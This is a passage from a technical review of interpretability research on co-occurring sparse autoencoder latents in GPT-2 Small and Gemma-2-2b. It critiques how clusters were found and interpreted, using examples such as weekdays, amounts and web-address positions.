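| Joint firing relative to chance | 50 | 20 | 1 |

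The overlap coefficient gives the parent and child a high score, but it would also give 0.9 to any latent paired with an unrelated one that is active on 90% of tokens. Phi is zero for independent latents but still scores the parent and child fairly low. The ratio to chance ranks all three pairs sensibly but becomes very large for rare latents. If two latents each fire only once in 2.048 million tokens, and happen to fire on the same token, their ratio is about two million and their Jaccard similarity is 1, the maximum. Anyone repeating the procedure would be wise to set a minimum count as well, whichever measure they use.

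*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than 10% of tokens are real features. If so, discounting very common latents could leave real features out of clusters. With a link threshold of 0.14, a latent that common could only link to latents active on at least 1.4% of tokens, but the average latent in a GPT-2 Small SAE with 24,576 latents is active on about 0.12%.

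### Cutting the graph into clusters

The Jaccard similarities define a graph in which each latent is a node and each co-occurring pair has a weighted link. At first, weak links connect almost all the latents, so Clarke and colleagues used a binary search to find a threshold for removing them. At each step, they deleted all links below the threshold and measured the largest connected group. If it had more than 200 latents, they needed a higher threshold, and otherwise they could try a lower one. The groups that remain are the clusters, and a latent with no remaining links is "isolated".

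The search sets one threshold for the whole graph, so the most densely linked region determines which links are cut everywhere else. In Gemma, the latents that fired on the beginning-of-text marker were so strongly linked that the search produced a very high threshold, which would have cut many weaker but more interesting links. Clarke and colleagues therefore excluded the marker.

Connected groups can also form chains. If latent A often fires with B, and B with C, all three share a cluster even if A and C never fire together. This is not always a fault, since hub-and-spoke clusters depend on it, but it means that two latents in the same cluster don't necessarily fire together. Two latents may also be linked only because both tend to fire with a third.

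The limit of 200 latents per group was chosen for convenience. A group that size would contain 26% of the latents in the narrowest GPT-2 Small SAE but 0.4% of those in the widest.

### Looking inside a cluster

To find out what a cluster responds to, Clarke and colleagues searched the SAE's training data for passages that activate its latents. For a cluster of five latents, each example becomes a list of five activations. They then applied principal component analysis to these lists and plotted the examples along the directions with the most variance. The plots use the actual strength of each activation, whereas the earlier counting step used the 1.5 threshold to treat each one as on or off.

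Separate arms in these plots are no evidence of composition. If a cluster has three equally common latents with similar strengths that never fire together, every example lies on one of three axes, and the plot shows three arms 120 degrees apart, whatever the latents mean. The informative examples lie between the arms, where two or more latents are active.

The plots also leave out every latent outside the cluster. This omission is serious in Gemma, where the latents that fired most strongly on a cluster's examples were less likely to belong to the cluster than in GPT-2 Small. A neat plot could therefore show the weaker part of the representation.

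Clarke and colleagues then read the plots by hand. For Gemma's SAEs with about 16,000 latents, they looked at clusters of five to seven latents and picked out interpretable ones. They describe the search as non-exhaustive, so their examples show that interpretable clusters exist but not how common they are.

### How common clusters are

Most latents were isolated, meaning that all their links fell below the threshold. Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters. The claim of independence is too strong, because the "dog" latent could easily be isolated even though it never fires without the "animal" latent.

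They also compared how often each pair of latents fired together with how often it would if the two were independent. This comparison doesn't depend on the link threshold. In both layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the observed rates were more spread out than the expected ones. Many pairs fired together much less often than chance, and some more often. A low rate is unsurprising when the two latents respond to different words, because a token can't be both words.

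The average rate of co-occurrence fell steadily as width increased, but much of this fall comes from the growing number of possible pairs. Once the number of active latents has levelled off at about 30, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs but leaves the number of active pairs per token unchanged, so the average rate falls to about a quarter of its previous value. Pairs that co-occurred more often than chance also became less common, which is more informative.

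Clusters also shrank as SAE width increased in both models, and a smaller fraction of latents belonged to a cluster, although that fraction eventually levelled off. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a narrow SAE has room only for general latents such as "red" and "circle", which it has to use together, whereas a wide one has room for a "red circle" latent. If so, the trend reflects the SAE's capacity and not necessarily how the model represents anything.

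The limit of 200 may also contribute. A narrow SAE with one cluster of 200 latents and 20 clusters of two would average about 11 latents per cluster. A wide SAE with one cluster of 200 and 2,000 clusters of two would average about 2, even though its largest cluster is the same size. Repeating the procedure at each width on shuffled activations, which keep each latent's frequency but remove any dependence between latents, would show how much of the decline comes from the method.

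In Gemma, SAEs with lower L0 also had smaller clusters on average. Some of this is expected, because fewer active latents form fewer pairs. Gemma Scope's layer 12 SAEs with about 16,000 latents range in L0 from 22 to 445. A token with 22 active latents has 231 active pairs, while a token with 445 has 98,790. Smaller clusters at low L0 don't necessarily mean better latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed on synthetic data that an L0 that is too low mixes correlated features into single latents. A mixture inside one latent doesn't show up as co-occurrence.

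Clarke and colleagues also calculated L0 with each cluster treated as a single unit, active if any of its latents is active. In Gemma this closely matched the L0 of individual latents. Grouping therefore barely reduces the number of active units, which means the latents active on a token mostly belong to different clusters or to none. The clusters explain only a small part of the co-occurrence in an SAE.

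A cluster may also omit some latents on its subject. GPT-2 Small's cluster for months lacks the latent for May, which exists in the SAE but is isolated. A Gemma cluster for number words is missing "one". To see whether the clustering was at fault, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect number words and looked for latents with similar directions. The most similar was the latent for "one", but it hardly ever fired with the others, so the procedure had correctly left it out. The researchers suspect feature absorption is the cause.

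### Other graphs of co-occurring latents

Other studies have built graphs or groups from latents that fire together, but most count co-occurrences over longer stretches of text. Li and colleagues counted two latents of a Gemma-2-2b SAE as co-occurring if both fired within the same 256 tokens. Their counts from 50,000 documents produced a few very large groups, including one for code and mathematics.

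*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) counts how often latents fire in the same sentence. The researchers ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model and first discarded latents that were not specific to biology, using history and geology textbooks for comparison. They set a separate activation threshold for each remaining latent, based on how strongly it usually fires, which avoids the drawback of a single cut-off like 1.5. Like Clarke and colleagues, they used Jaccard similarity, but they kept each latent's strongest links instead of applying one threshold to the whole graph. This prevents a dense region from dominating the graph, but it gives even poorly connected latents some links, so the graph can't be used to count isolated latents.

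Counting co-firing by sentence or document is useful for mapping topics, but it is poor evidence of composition. A sentence about a red car parked by a circular fountain would link "red" with "circle" even though it mentions no red circle. In one example from Winnicki and colleagues, a latent described as "yellow" is linked to one for national parks because of sentences that were mostly about Yellowstone. They therefore label each link using the sentences in which both latents fire, instead of relying on the latents' descriptions.

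Two studies avoid the weaknesses of Jaccard similarity in different ways. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for "feature families" of a general parent and its more specific children, using SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of abstracts on which both were active by the number on which one of them was active, and kept pairs scoring above 0.1. Dividing by the count for "dog" gives the dog–animal pair a score of 1, because "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. But an unrelated parent that is active on more than 10% of abstracts would also pass by chance.

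They then kept only the strongest links that form a tree, and pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. The result looks like a hierarchy whatever the data, so a family's shape is not in itself evidence of a real hierarchy. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that met their standard for interpretability. Clarke and colleagues found only a small fraction of latents in clusters, but the figures are hard to compare because one study counts latents firing together in whole abstracts and the other on single tokens.

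*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies models of single cells, corrects for chance directly. It scores each pair by pointwise mutual information, the base-2 logarithm of how often the two latents fire together divided by how often they would by chance. The two linked pairs in the table would score 5.6 and 4.3, and the independent pair 0. It keeps a link only if shuffled data would produce a score that high less than one time in a thousand. Because an SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, up to 134,000 could still pass by chance.

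The studies also differ in how they check their groups. Li and colleagues tested whether latents that fire together have similar decoder directions. The agreement was far greater than with shuffled labels or random directions, and greatest when they used phi to measure firing together. That doesn't make phi the best measure for finding parts, because separate parts such as "pet" and "dog" need not have similar directions.

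O'Neill and colleagues had a language model describe each family and then predict which abstracts would activate it. The median F1 was between 0.73 and 0.86, so most families had a recognisable subject. They also report that latents co-occurred more within families than between them, but this is weak support because they had built the families from co-occurrence.

Winnicki and colleagues compared their graph with the textbook's chapters. At the sentence level, links between latents associated with the same chapter made up 87% of the total link weight. This share may be partly due to the filter, which favours latents concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. Clusters could also be checked for stability. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) reports that its groups stayed the same under different settings and random seeds, although its graphs connect the tokens around a single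 latent rather than latents that fire together. Clarke and colleagues' clusters could be tested the same way by varying the activation threshold and the limit of 200.

The strongest check on a cluster is to change its latents and see how the model's output changes. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma-2-2b. They linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a short prompt, and excluded latents active on more than 1% of tokens in general. Some of the groups corresponded to a country, and others to a relation such as "capital city". When they switched off the group for China and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. Swaps like this succeeded in 96% of tests on country facts,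 75% on translation and 48% on verb forms.

These groups clearly affect the model's answers, an effect Clarke and colleagues did not test for in their clusters. But every link in these groups joins latents in two different layers, and latents in neighbouring layers may fire together because the model is carrying the same information forward. A correlation above 0.9 is also easy to reach in a short prompt, since two latents that fire only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1. The swaps therefore don't show whether latents within a single layer, like those in Clarke and colleagues' clusters, combine as parts.

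## Reading the clusters: amounts, weekdays and positions

Clarke and colleagues sort the clusters they could interpret into two kinds. In some, the latents seem to combine as parts of a meaning, while in others, several latents fire on an ambiguous word. They found all the examples by eye, so these are the most readable clusters, not typical ones.

| Cluster | Model and layer | SAE width | Latents described |
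|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts ("some of", "all of") | Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | 16,384 | 4 |
| Weekdays | GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 24,576 | 8 |
| Months | GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 24,576 | A hub and month latents, without May |
| Position in web addresses | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 24,576 | 5 |
| Number words | Gemma-2-2b, layer 0 | 16,384 | 2 that follow the number's size |
| Ordinals ("first", "second") | Gemma-2-2b, layer 21 | 16,384 | 5 |
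| Uses of "how" | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 24,576 | 5 |
| Possessives | Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | 16,384 | 3 main ones |

### Amounts

The amounts cluster fires on the word "of" after an expression of quantity, as in "some of the youngsters". One latent, the hub, is active on every example. When it fires alone, the phrase is usually "one of". The other three latents fire alongside it, one for "one of n", meaning one member of a group of known size, one for "some of" and one for "all of".

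Two combinations of latents have their own meanings. When the "some of" and "all of" latents are both active, the phrase is typically "most of". When the "one of n" and "all of" latents are both active, it is typically "each of" or "both of". Four latents therefore cover six kinds of phrase, which would take six latents in a local code.

The hub seems to represent any quantity followed by "of", with "one" as the default when the other latents don't fire. Clarke and colleagues describe it as a latent for strictly "one of", but it also fires on "all of them", so it can't mean "one".

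"Some" and "all" also don't combine the way "red" and "circle" do. A red circle is both red and a circle, while "most" lies between "some" and "all". The two latents look more like the ends of a scale, and their strengths fit this. When the "some of" latent is stronger, the phrase tends to mean a smaller amount, such as "many of". When the "all of" latent is stronger, it tends to mean a larger one, such as "almost all of". Both latents are active in each case, so only their relative strength distinguishes the phrases, much as one latent's strength encoded the order of two items in the toy transformer.

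The evidence for this scale is each latent's average activation on each type of phrase, but the phrases were sorted roughly. The sorting code that Clarke and colleagues published puts "many of", "most of", "almost all of" and "nearly all of" into a single group, so it can't separate "many of" from "almost all of". The finer ordering must come from another sorting that they did not publish. The code also searches the whole surrounding passage for a phrase, so a passage with "some of" in one sentence and "all of" in the next would count towards both groups, whichever "of" had activated the latents. The group for "each of" also includes "either of" and "neither of", which don't mean "all".

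Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations on "of" can't depend on later words. Yet one of the examples for the "one of n" latent is "just one of five members", where "five" comes after "of". The latent must be responding to something earlier in the text, or to a prediction that a number will follow. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that "one of" and "one of n" are the least clearly separated groups, and suggest that their labels may have missed a total mentioned far from the "of".

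Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent in many public SAEs, provides a little independent support for the label "all of". It lists the ten tokens that this latent's decoder direction promotes most. Two are "Entire" and "Tutte" (Italian for "all"), though most seem unrelated to quantity. The site's automatic description, that the latent fires on the word "of" in various contexts, would fit all four latents equally well.

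Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in layer 18, so the pattern is not limited to one SAE. They also examined another layer 12 SAE of the same width, which averaged 22 active latents per token instead of about 80. It had a similar cluster of five latents, but the categories were much more distinct, which they took as a sign of less compositional encoding.

Both SAEs describe the same activations, so the difference can't come from the model. How compositional the amounts look depends at least partly on how many latents the SAE can use at once. The comparison doesn't show which description is closer to how the model represents amounts. A low L0 might remove unnecessary mixing between latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests showed that an L0 below the true value can also force separate features into one latent.

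### Weekdays

GPT-2 Small usually includes the space before a word in the word's token. This makes " Friday" in the middle of a sentence and "Friday" after a bracket two different tokens, so the seven days have 14 tokens in total.

The weekday cluster covers these 14 tokens with eight latents. Seven of them each fire on one day, and the eighth, the hub, fires when the leading space is missing. Only the Friday latent is active on " Friday", while "Friday" activates both the Friday latent and the hub, at roughly equal strength. In general, a local code needs $2n$ latents to represent $n$ words with and without a leading space, but this code needs only $n + 1$, because an inactive hub is enough to indicate the space.

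The hub is Clarke and colleagues' best example of a latent that a researcher would misread in isolation. It looks like a second latent for Tuesday, because it activates mainly on "Tuesday" tokens and closely resembles the cluster's actual Tuesday latent. They saw its connection with missing spaces only when they plotted it together with the other seven latents. Its activation pattern also suggests that the hub does not represent missing spaces alone, because a latent that did would not be expected to activate mainly on one weekday.

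According to Neuronpedia, this SAE's input is the activations entering the first block of GPT-2 Small, before the model has used any context. At that point, an activation vector is the sum of a stored vector for the token and another for its position in the text. The cluster therefore reflects how GPT-2 Small stores its vocabulary, and it isn't evidence that the model combines a day with a missing space in any later computation.

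Sharing latents between tokens is also unsurprising here. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, about twice as many as this SAE has latents, so not every token can have its own latent.

A day latent fires more strongly on " Friday" than on " Fri". A simple explanation is that the stored vector for " Fri" is less similar to the latent's direction. Clarke and colleagues suggest instead that the latent's strength might reflect certainty that the token is that day, but the model has nothing to be uncertain about before it has used any context.

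In a plot of the activations, the days form concentric rings, with tokens farther from the centre when their day latent fires more strongly. Full names with a space are on the outer ring, full names without a space are on the middle ring, and the innermost ring seems to be largely abbreviations such as " Mon". The day latent therefore fires more weakly when the space is missing. If "Friday" were simply the Friday part plus a missing-space part, the Friday latent should keep its full strength. Instead, the hub seems to take over part of its activation, which resembles the partial absorption in Chanin's toy model.

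The direction of the Friday latent supports the same conclusion. (Clarke and colleagues call this latent Monday in one place, but it is clearly Friday.) On Neuronpedia, the latent's scores for the tokens it promotes are 3.32 for " Friday", 2.85 for " Thursday" and 2.80 for "Friday". GPT-2 Small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so in layer 0 these scores roughly indicate which tokens the latent's direction resembles. The direction is about as close to " Thursday", with a leading space, as to "Friday" without one. The latent seems to combine the day, the leading space and something that all weekdays share, and to that extent it is itself a composed latent.

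### The order of the days

The days also appear around the rings in calendar order. Clarke and colleagues compare this with the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), and infer that a latent's direction in the plot encodes its relation to the other days.

It is unclear how the latents' activations could contain this order. According to Clarke and colleagues, each day latent fires only on its own day. If that were exactly true, and all seven fired equally often and equally strongly, swapping any two days would leave the data unchanged, so nothing in the data would place Monday next to Tuesday. The order must come from weak activations on neighbouring days, from differences in how often or how strongly the latents fire, or from chance.

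The decoder directions are clearer evidence of calendar order, at least for the months. Neuronpedia shows that the May latent most promotes " May" and "May", followed by June (2.35) and April (2.33), then March and July (both 2.19), then August and February (both 2.03). The scores fall with distance from May in either direction. This order is in the model's stored vectors, so researchers can find it without checking which latents fire together.

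### The months and the missing May

The months cluster has the same structure, with month latents and a hub that marks a missing space. It doesn't include the latent for May, which is isolated. If each of the other eleven months has its own latent, the cluster covers 22 tokens with 12 latents.

The May latent fires often enough to be included. According to Neuronpedia, it fires on 0.023% of tokens and the hub on 0.033%, so their Jaccard similarity could be as high as 0.70. The May latent must fire with the hub less often than the other month latents do. One possible reason is that "May" without a space often begins a sentence as a verb, which might make its stored vector less like those of the other months. Clarke and colleagues do not explain why May is missing.

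The months hub also shows how limited this kind of composition is. According to Neuronpedia, the ten tokens it promotes most are all month names without a leading space (every month except January and May). The hub stands for "month name without a space", and the weekdays have a separate hub. A fully compositional code would use one latent for missing spaces in both families and in other words too. The site's automatic descriptions of the months hub mention only dates, not the missing spaces.

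Clarke and colleagues list several more clusters in GPT-2 Small's layer 0 in which a hub marks one change to many words. One hub separates British "-ise" spellings from American "-ize", another separates "-ist" from "-ism", and a third separates "German" from "Germans". They also found smaller examples in Gemma-2-2b. In one, three latents cover four combinations, with one latent separating past from present and the other two separating "start" from "begin".

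This last case has the same two-by-two structure as the toy experiment by Anders and colleagues, where SAEs mostly learned the combinations. The Gemma SAE seems to have learned something closer to the parts. But the toy SAEs had four latents for four combinations, whereas the Gemma SAE has to divide 16,384 latents among everything the model represents, so it gains more from covering four combinations with three latents.

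### Position in web addresses

The web-address cluster fires on the characters after the slash in short links to social media, such as the "e2zNEIdX" in a Twitter link. These strings are nearly random, so their tokens are often only one or two characters long.

Clarke and colleagues looked at single-character tokens and numbered them from the start of the string. They plotted positions 0 to 10 because few examples went further. In the plot of activations, the tokens were arranged by position. Four of the five latents indicate position, with different latents active in different parts of the string. The fifth fires mainly on lower-case letters.

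They argue that the code is compositional because a few latents distinguish positions only one character apart, whereas a local code would need a latent for each position. If they are right, combinations of active latents should distinguish more positions than there are latents.

If each of the four latents is active over one unbroken stretch of the string, then knowing which latents are active isn't enough to identify all eleven positions. Four stretches have eight ends, which cut the string into at most nine sections. None of the four is active in the first or last section, so those two share the same set of active latents, and there are at most eight different sets. Even with five such latents, the limit would be ten. The rest of the information would have to come from the latents' strengths.

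That may well happen, but nobody has shown it. Clarke and colleagues report average activations at each position. These averages can change smoothly along the string even if individual tokens vary too much for their positions to be read. They planned to train classifiers to predict position from the latents and compare them with classifiers trained on the model's full activations. Without that comparison, the accuracy of the code is unknown.

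Success would still not show whether the code is compositional. The beginning and middle of a string are ranges of a single property, position, unlike "red" and "circle", which are different properties. Latents that cover overlapping ranges could together give an accurate position without encoding separate properties.

### Number words and ordinals

Clarke and colleagues expected similar behaviour from number words but did not find it. The number cluster responds to the words "two" to "ten", but not to digits or to "one", possibly because of feature absorption. The strengths of two latents in the cluster follow the size of the number, which Clarke and colleagues classify as encoding by strength, without composition. They found no other cluster in that layer that separated the numbers more cleanly, and they say they don't know why the model's web addresses and number words differ in this way.

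The distinction is not clear-cut. Clarke and colleagues call the amounts cluster compositional, where the relative strength of two latents separates "many of" from "almost all of", but not the number cluster, where the strengths of two latents separate "three" from "eight". The main difference seems to be that the "some of" and "all of" latents each have a recognisable meaning, while neither number latent has an obvious one.

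Word frequency may also confound the number result. Larger number words are mostly rarer in text, so a latent whose strength follows size might partly be following frequency. Clarke and colleagues rescaled the activations to account for having fewer examples with large numbers. That corrects the comparison between groups of examples, but it can't change what the SAE learned from unbalanced training data.

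The ordinals are encoded in two ways. "First", "second" and "third" have latents that respond fairly specifically to them. Higher ordinals are distinguished by the strength of a single latent, or possibly by its strength relative to one other, and beyond "fourth" or "fifth" the plot no longer separates them clearly. To check whether the scarcity of high ordinals in ordinary text caused this, Clarke and colleagues wrote prompts with equal numbers of each word from "zeroth" to "tenth".

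Three latents in the ordinals cluster have "first" among the examples that activate them most strongly. Someone who looked only at those examples would conclude that the SAE had three copies of the same latent. The plots for the whole cluster show that one of the three responds mainly to "first", while the other two fire about equally on all the ordinals. This supports reading latents in groups, but it isn't necessarily evidence of composition. Testing each latent separately on a balanced list of ordinals would have revealed the same difference.

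### Uses of "how"

In the clusters that Clarke and colleagues attribute to ambiguity, most latents have a clear meaning, and several fire together on examples that seem to fall between those meanings.

The "how" cluster separates three uses of the word: degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how doctors can ethically use") and direct questions ("How did you guys meet?"). In intermediate cases, such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement, the activation is divided among latents. The researchers suggest that several latents fire because the model is maintaining more than one possible reading.

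As with "one of n", GPT-2 Small's activations on "how" can't depend on whether "difficult" or "doctors" comes next. The published examples suggest that the latents respond to the words before "how". The degree examples include "just how" and "you have no idea how", while the manner examples include "guidelines on how" and "recommendations on how". One manner example continues "how much wetland methane", which is a question of degree. This mismatch makes sense if the latent is responding to the preceding "conclusions about".

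This makes uncertainty more plausible, because even when the full sentence is clear, the model has to predict what follows "how" without the rest of it. But it also weakens the researchers' evidence, since they judged ambiguity from phrases that the model had only partly processed. The model's next-word probabilities would be a better measure. If two latents represent two open readings, GPT-2 Small should give substantial probability to continuations of both kinds when both latents fire. Clarke and colleagues do not report these probabilities.

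The three uses also overlap. "How bad is his rampage", one of the examples of a direct question, is also about degree. If the latents for questions and for degree both fired on a sentence like that, the cause could be composition, because both descriptions are true, or uncertainty about which one applies. The cluster alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Possessives

The possessives cluster in Gemma-2-2b fires on the "s" after an apostrophe, or on the apostrophe itself when no "s" follows. The possessor comes before these tokens, so the model has already seen it. Clarke and colleagues identify three main latents: one for inanimate things ("the square lattice's threshold"), one for specific people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and one for people in general ("the sellers' promise").

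The "inanimate" label fits its latent's eight published examples well, but the other two labels are doubtful. The eight examples for specific people include "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals", which don't refer to anyone specific. Most of the eight are parts of names or set phrases, such as "Walker's Cay" and "Woman's Hour", and that might be what the latent detects. The eight examples for people in general include the surnames Jones and Majors. All eight of these have an apostrophe with no "s" after it, whereas all the examples for specific people have the "s", so spelling may explain much of the difference between these two latents.

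Clarke and colleagues found that, for examples between two corners of the plot, one latent's activation falls roughly in a straight line as the other's rises. They take this as a sign that the latents fire together more in ambiguous cases. The straight line is partly built into the method. A point's position is a weighted sum of the latents' activations, so moving from one latent's corner towards another's must reduce the first activation and increase the second. The existence of examples between the corners is more informative, but people would need to judge those examples without seeing the activations to establish whether they are actually ambiguous.

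### What Clarke and colleagues concluded

Some clusters look compositional, and Clarke and colleagues infer from them that SAEs can extract features the model encodes compositionally, and that co-occurrence may be a way to find these features. They call this "particularly surprising" because SAE training favours local codes and the toy SAEs of Anders and colleagues had failed to recover the component features.

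The result is less surprising than it seems, because their capacity explanation doesn't require composition in the model, only an SAE so narrow that it has to use general latents together. They apply this explanation to the web addresses, where a larger SAE might have a latent for each position, and say that the cluster "may not reflect composition in the underlying LM at all". The weekday cluster seems to be a clear example of the same limit, since its SAE has half as many latents as GPT-2 Small has tokens in its vocabulary.

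They expect clusters caused by ambiguity might grow in wider SAEs, as more readings get their own latents, while clusters caused by composition shrink. But a wide SAE might also learn a separate latent for each ambiguous mixture. They leave open which would happen, and whether co-occurrence would disappear in a large enough SAE.

Clarke and colleagues seem to have become less convinced that latents need to be read in groups. In the abstract of an October talk, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) wrote that only some of the clusters' meanings could be found by looking at latents independently. Two months later, Clarke and colleagues concluded that latents remain "largely independently interpretable" even within clusters, with the weekday hub as the main exception. The later view fits their examples better. In the amounts cluster, for instance, the separate meanings of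 "some of" and "all of" are enough to predict roughly what the two mean together.

None of these examples includes an experiment that changes the latents and measures the effect on the model's output. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom's funding proposal for the project, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, listed probes and interventions on groups of latents as a stretch goal that would give "more conclusive evidence". In a comment on the proposal, Bloom compared SAEs to an imperfect microscope and the project to examining one of the scratches on its lens.

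## Telling composition from other causes of co-occurrence

A "red" latent and a "circle" latent may fire together because the language model represents a red circle as the sum of two parts. Two latents can also fire together because a word is ambiguous, the whole passage concerns one topic, a specific latent has partly absorbed a general one, or the latents cover neighbouring stretches of a manifold, a curved shape along which a concept varies. The SAE may also be too narrow to have a latent for each combination, so that the parts exist in the SAE but not in the model. Knowing what pattern composition itself would produce helps to tell these causes apart.

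### Coloured shapes at chance and above it

That trace is easy to calculate for Olah's coloured shapes. Suppose every token is a coloured shape, all 15 combinations of five colours and three shapes are equally common, and an SAE has a perfect latent for each colour and each shape. "Red" would fire on 1/5 of tokens, "circle" on 1/3, and both on 1/15, which is the rate expected by chance (1/5 × 1/3). A method that looks for latents that fire together more often than expected by chance would therefore find no cluster, even though the code is fully compositional.

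Now suppose that only 1% of tokens are coloured shapes. "Red" fires on 0.2% of tokens, "circle" on 0.33% and both on 0.067%. If the two latents were independent, they would fire together on 0.00067% of tokens, so they co-occur 100 times as often as expected by chance. Yet red and circle are no more closely related than before. The ratio is 100 because both latents are inactive on the other 99% of tokens, and it would be the same for any colour and any shape. Co-occurrence above chance is therefore evidence that two latents share a domain, which can happen for many reasons besides composition.

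Jaccard similarity, which Clarke and colleagues used, is 1/7 (about 0.14) in both cases. With $m$ colours and $n$ shapes, all equally common, it is $1/(m+n-1)$ however rare coloured shapes are. A link threshold just below 0.14 would therefore cluster latents that fire together exactly as often as chance predicts. The same threshold would miss a composition of twenty colours and twenty shapes, for which the similarity is only 0.026.

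*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses normalised mutual information, which does correct for chance, since it is zero for independent latents. It measures how much knowing one latent's on/off state reduces uncertainty about the other's, divided by the geometric mean of the two latents' entropies. The study linked the top 1% of pairs by this measure and obtained 814 clusters. However, the score for "red" and "circle" rises from 0 to 0.15 when coloured shapes become rare, so this measure also responds to a shared domain.

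| Measure for "red" and "circle" | Every token is a coloured shape | 1% of tokens are coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint firing relative to chance | 1 | 100 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0 | 0.15 |

The pattern of links is more informative than their strength. Each colour should link to each shape, for a total of 15 links. Colours should not link to other colours, or shapes to other shapes, because a shape has only one colour. A hub with spokes is the special case with a single latent on one side, as in the weekday cluster, where "missing space" links to the seven days.

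The missing links can be hard to establish. If coloured shapes made up 0.1% of the 2.048 million tokens that Clarke and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 Small, we would expect "red" and "blue" to fire together less than once by chance, so finding no joint firings wouldn't be evidence that the two exclude each other. But about 2,000 of those tokens would be coloured shapes. If "red" and "blue" were independent on those, they would fire together on about 80, so finding no joint firings there would be strong evidence of exclusion.

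### Recounting within the domain

This suggests a second count for any cluster, restricted to the tokens in its domain. The domain has to be defined from the text, for example as all uses of the word "how" or all names of weekdays. Defining it as the tokens on which at least one of the latents fires would make unrelated latents appear to exclude each other. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 10% of tokens fire together on 1%, and at least one of them fires on 19%. Within that 19%, each latent fires on 53% of tokens, so chance would predict joint firing on 28% of them, but the actual rate is 5%.

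The causes predict different results for this second count, and also for how strongly the latents fire together.

| Cause | Expected links | Joint firing within the domain | Strengths when both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Between sets of parts, none within a set | At chance between sets, never within a set | Same as when each fires without the other |
| Ambiguity | Between competing readings | Below chance, mostly where the model's prediction is divided | One falls as the other rises |
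| Shared topic | Between almost any latents on the topic | Near chance, spread over many unrelated tokens | No particular relation |
| Absorption | Between a general latent and some of its specific ones | Below chance | General latent weaker than usual |
| Manifold covered by several latents | Between neighbouring values | Above chance for neighbours, never for distant values | One falls as the other rises |

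The table has no separate row for a narrow SAE because a narrow SAE would produce the same evidence as composition, whether or not the model represents the parts.

When a word is ambiguous, the latents for its different meanings can fire together more often than chance over all tokens, but less often than chance within uses of that word. Suppose "how" makes up 0.2% of tokens, and the latents for questions and for degree fire only on "how". Each fires on 40% of its uses, and both fire on 5%. Over all tokens, they fire together about 150 times as often as chance predicts. Within uses of "how", chance predicts 16%, so they fire together only about a third as often as chance predicts. The two meanings are usually alternatives, and their latents look associated over all tokens only because neither fires on the rest of the text.

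Topics are harder to separate from composition, because both predict that latents fire together at close to the chance rate within the domain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) gives a clear example of shared context. It links the SAE latents of a driving model when their on/off states have a correlation of at least 0.35. The links formed four clusters of 27 to 64 latents, which tracked the car's intended route and its speed. The latents in a cluster probably fire together because scenes with the same manoeuvre share many properties, each with its own latents. The largest cluster is unlikely to represent 64 parts of one manoeuvre.

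In text, shifting one latent's activations by a few tokens would help to identify when two latents co-occur because of a shared topic. A latent for legal text and a latent for formal English are both active throughout a court judgment, so they would still overlap after the shift. The latents for a day and a missing space should lose most of their overlap, because both respond to the same token.

Absorption mostly removes co-occurrence, and only partial absorption produces a link. The weekday cluster may be an example of partial absorption. In a discussion with Chanin, Clarke said that when the hub and a day latent are both active, each has roughly half the strength that the day latent has alone.

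Chanin has tried to detect mixed latents from the distribution of their activations. In a toy SAE, this distribution had one peak for clean latents and four for mixed latents, because a mixed latent fires at a different strength for each set of features it responds to. Chanin has struggled to make the method work for real language models, perhaps because the peaks overlap. Chanin also expects a circular concept to produce extra peaks without absorption, since points on a circle align with a latent's direction to different degrees.

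### Hubs and complete graphs

In the same discussion, Clarke conjectured that the shape of a cluster's graph could distinguish composition from ambiguity. Compositional clusters seemed to form a hub with spokes, while ambiguous ones seemed to have links between nearly all their latents. The amounts cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fits this pattern, and its counterpart in layer 18 looked both less compositional and less like a hub with spokes.

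The conjecture is plausible, because one modifier can apply to many mutually exclusive things, while any two readings of a word can overlap. Clarke gave the web-address cluster as a counterexample, because its latents seemed to combine to give a token's position, but its graph has no hub.

The coloured shapes are another counterexample. Their eight latents have 15 of the 28 possible links, so the graph is neither a hub with spokes nor complete. Composition can also produce a complete graph. For example, the same word could be plural, capitalised and missing a space, so the latents for these three on/off properties could all be linked to each other.

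Hubs have other causes too. A general latent for "how" would be a hub if latents for its separate uses rarely overlapped, and an "animal" latent would be a hub for "dog" and "cat". Raising the link threshold removes a complete graph's weakest links first, which can leave a hub with spokes or a chain. The graph's shape is useful mainly for showing which links are missing, and the second count is needed to confirm that they are.

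### Manifolds covered by several latents

The web addresses make more sense if position is a single feature with many values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how SAEs represent such features. It models an activation vector as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. The usual picture of one direction per feature is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

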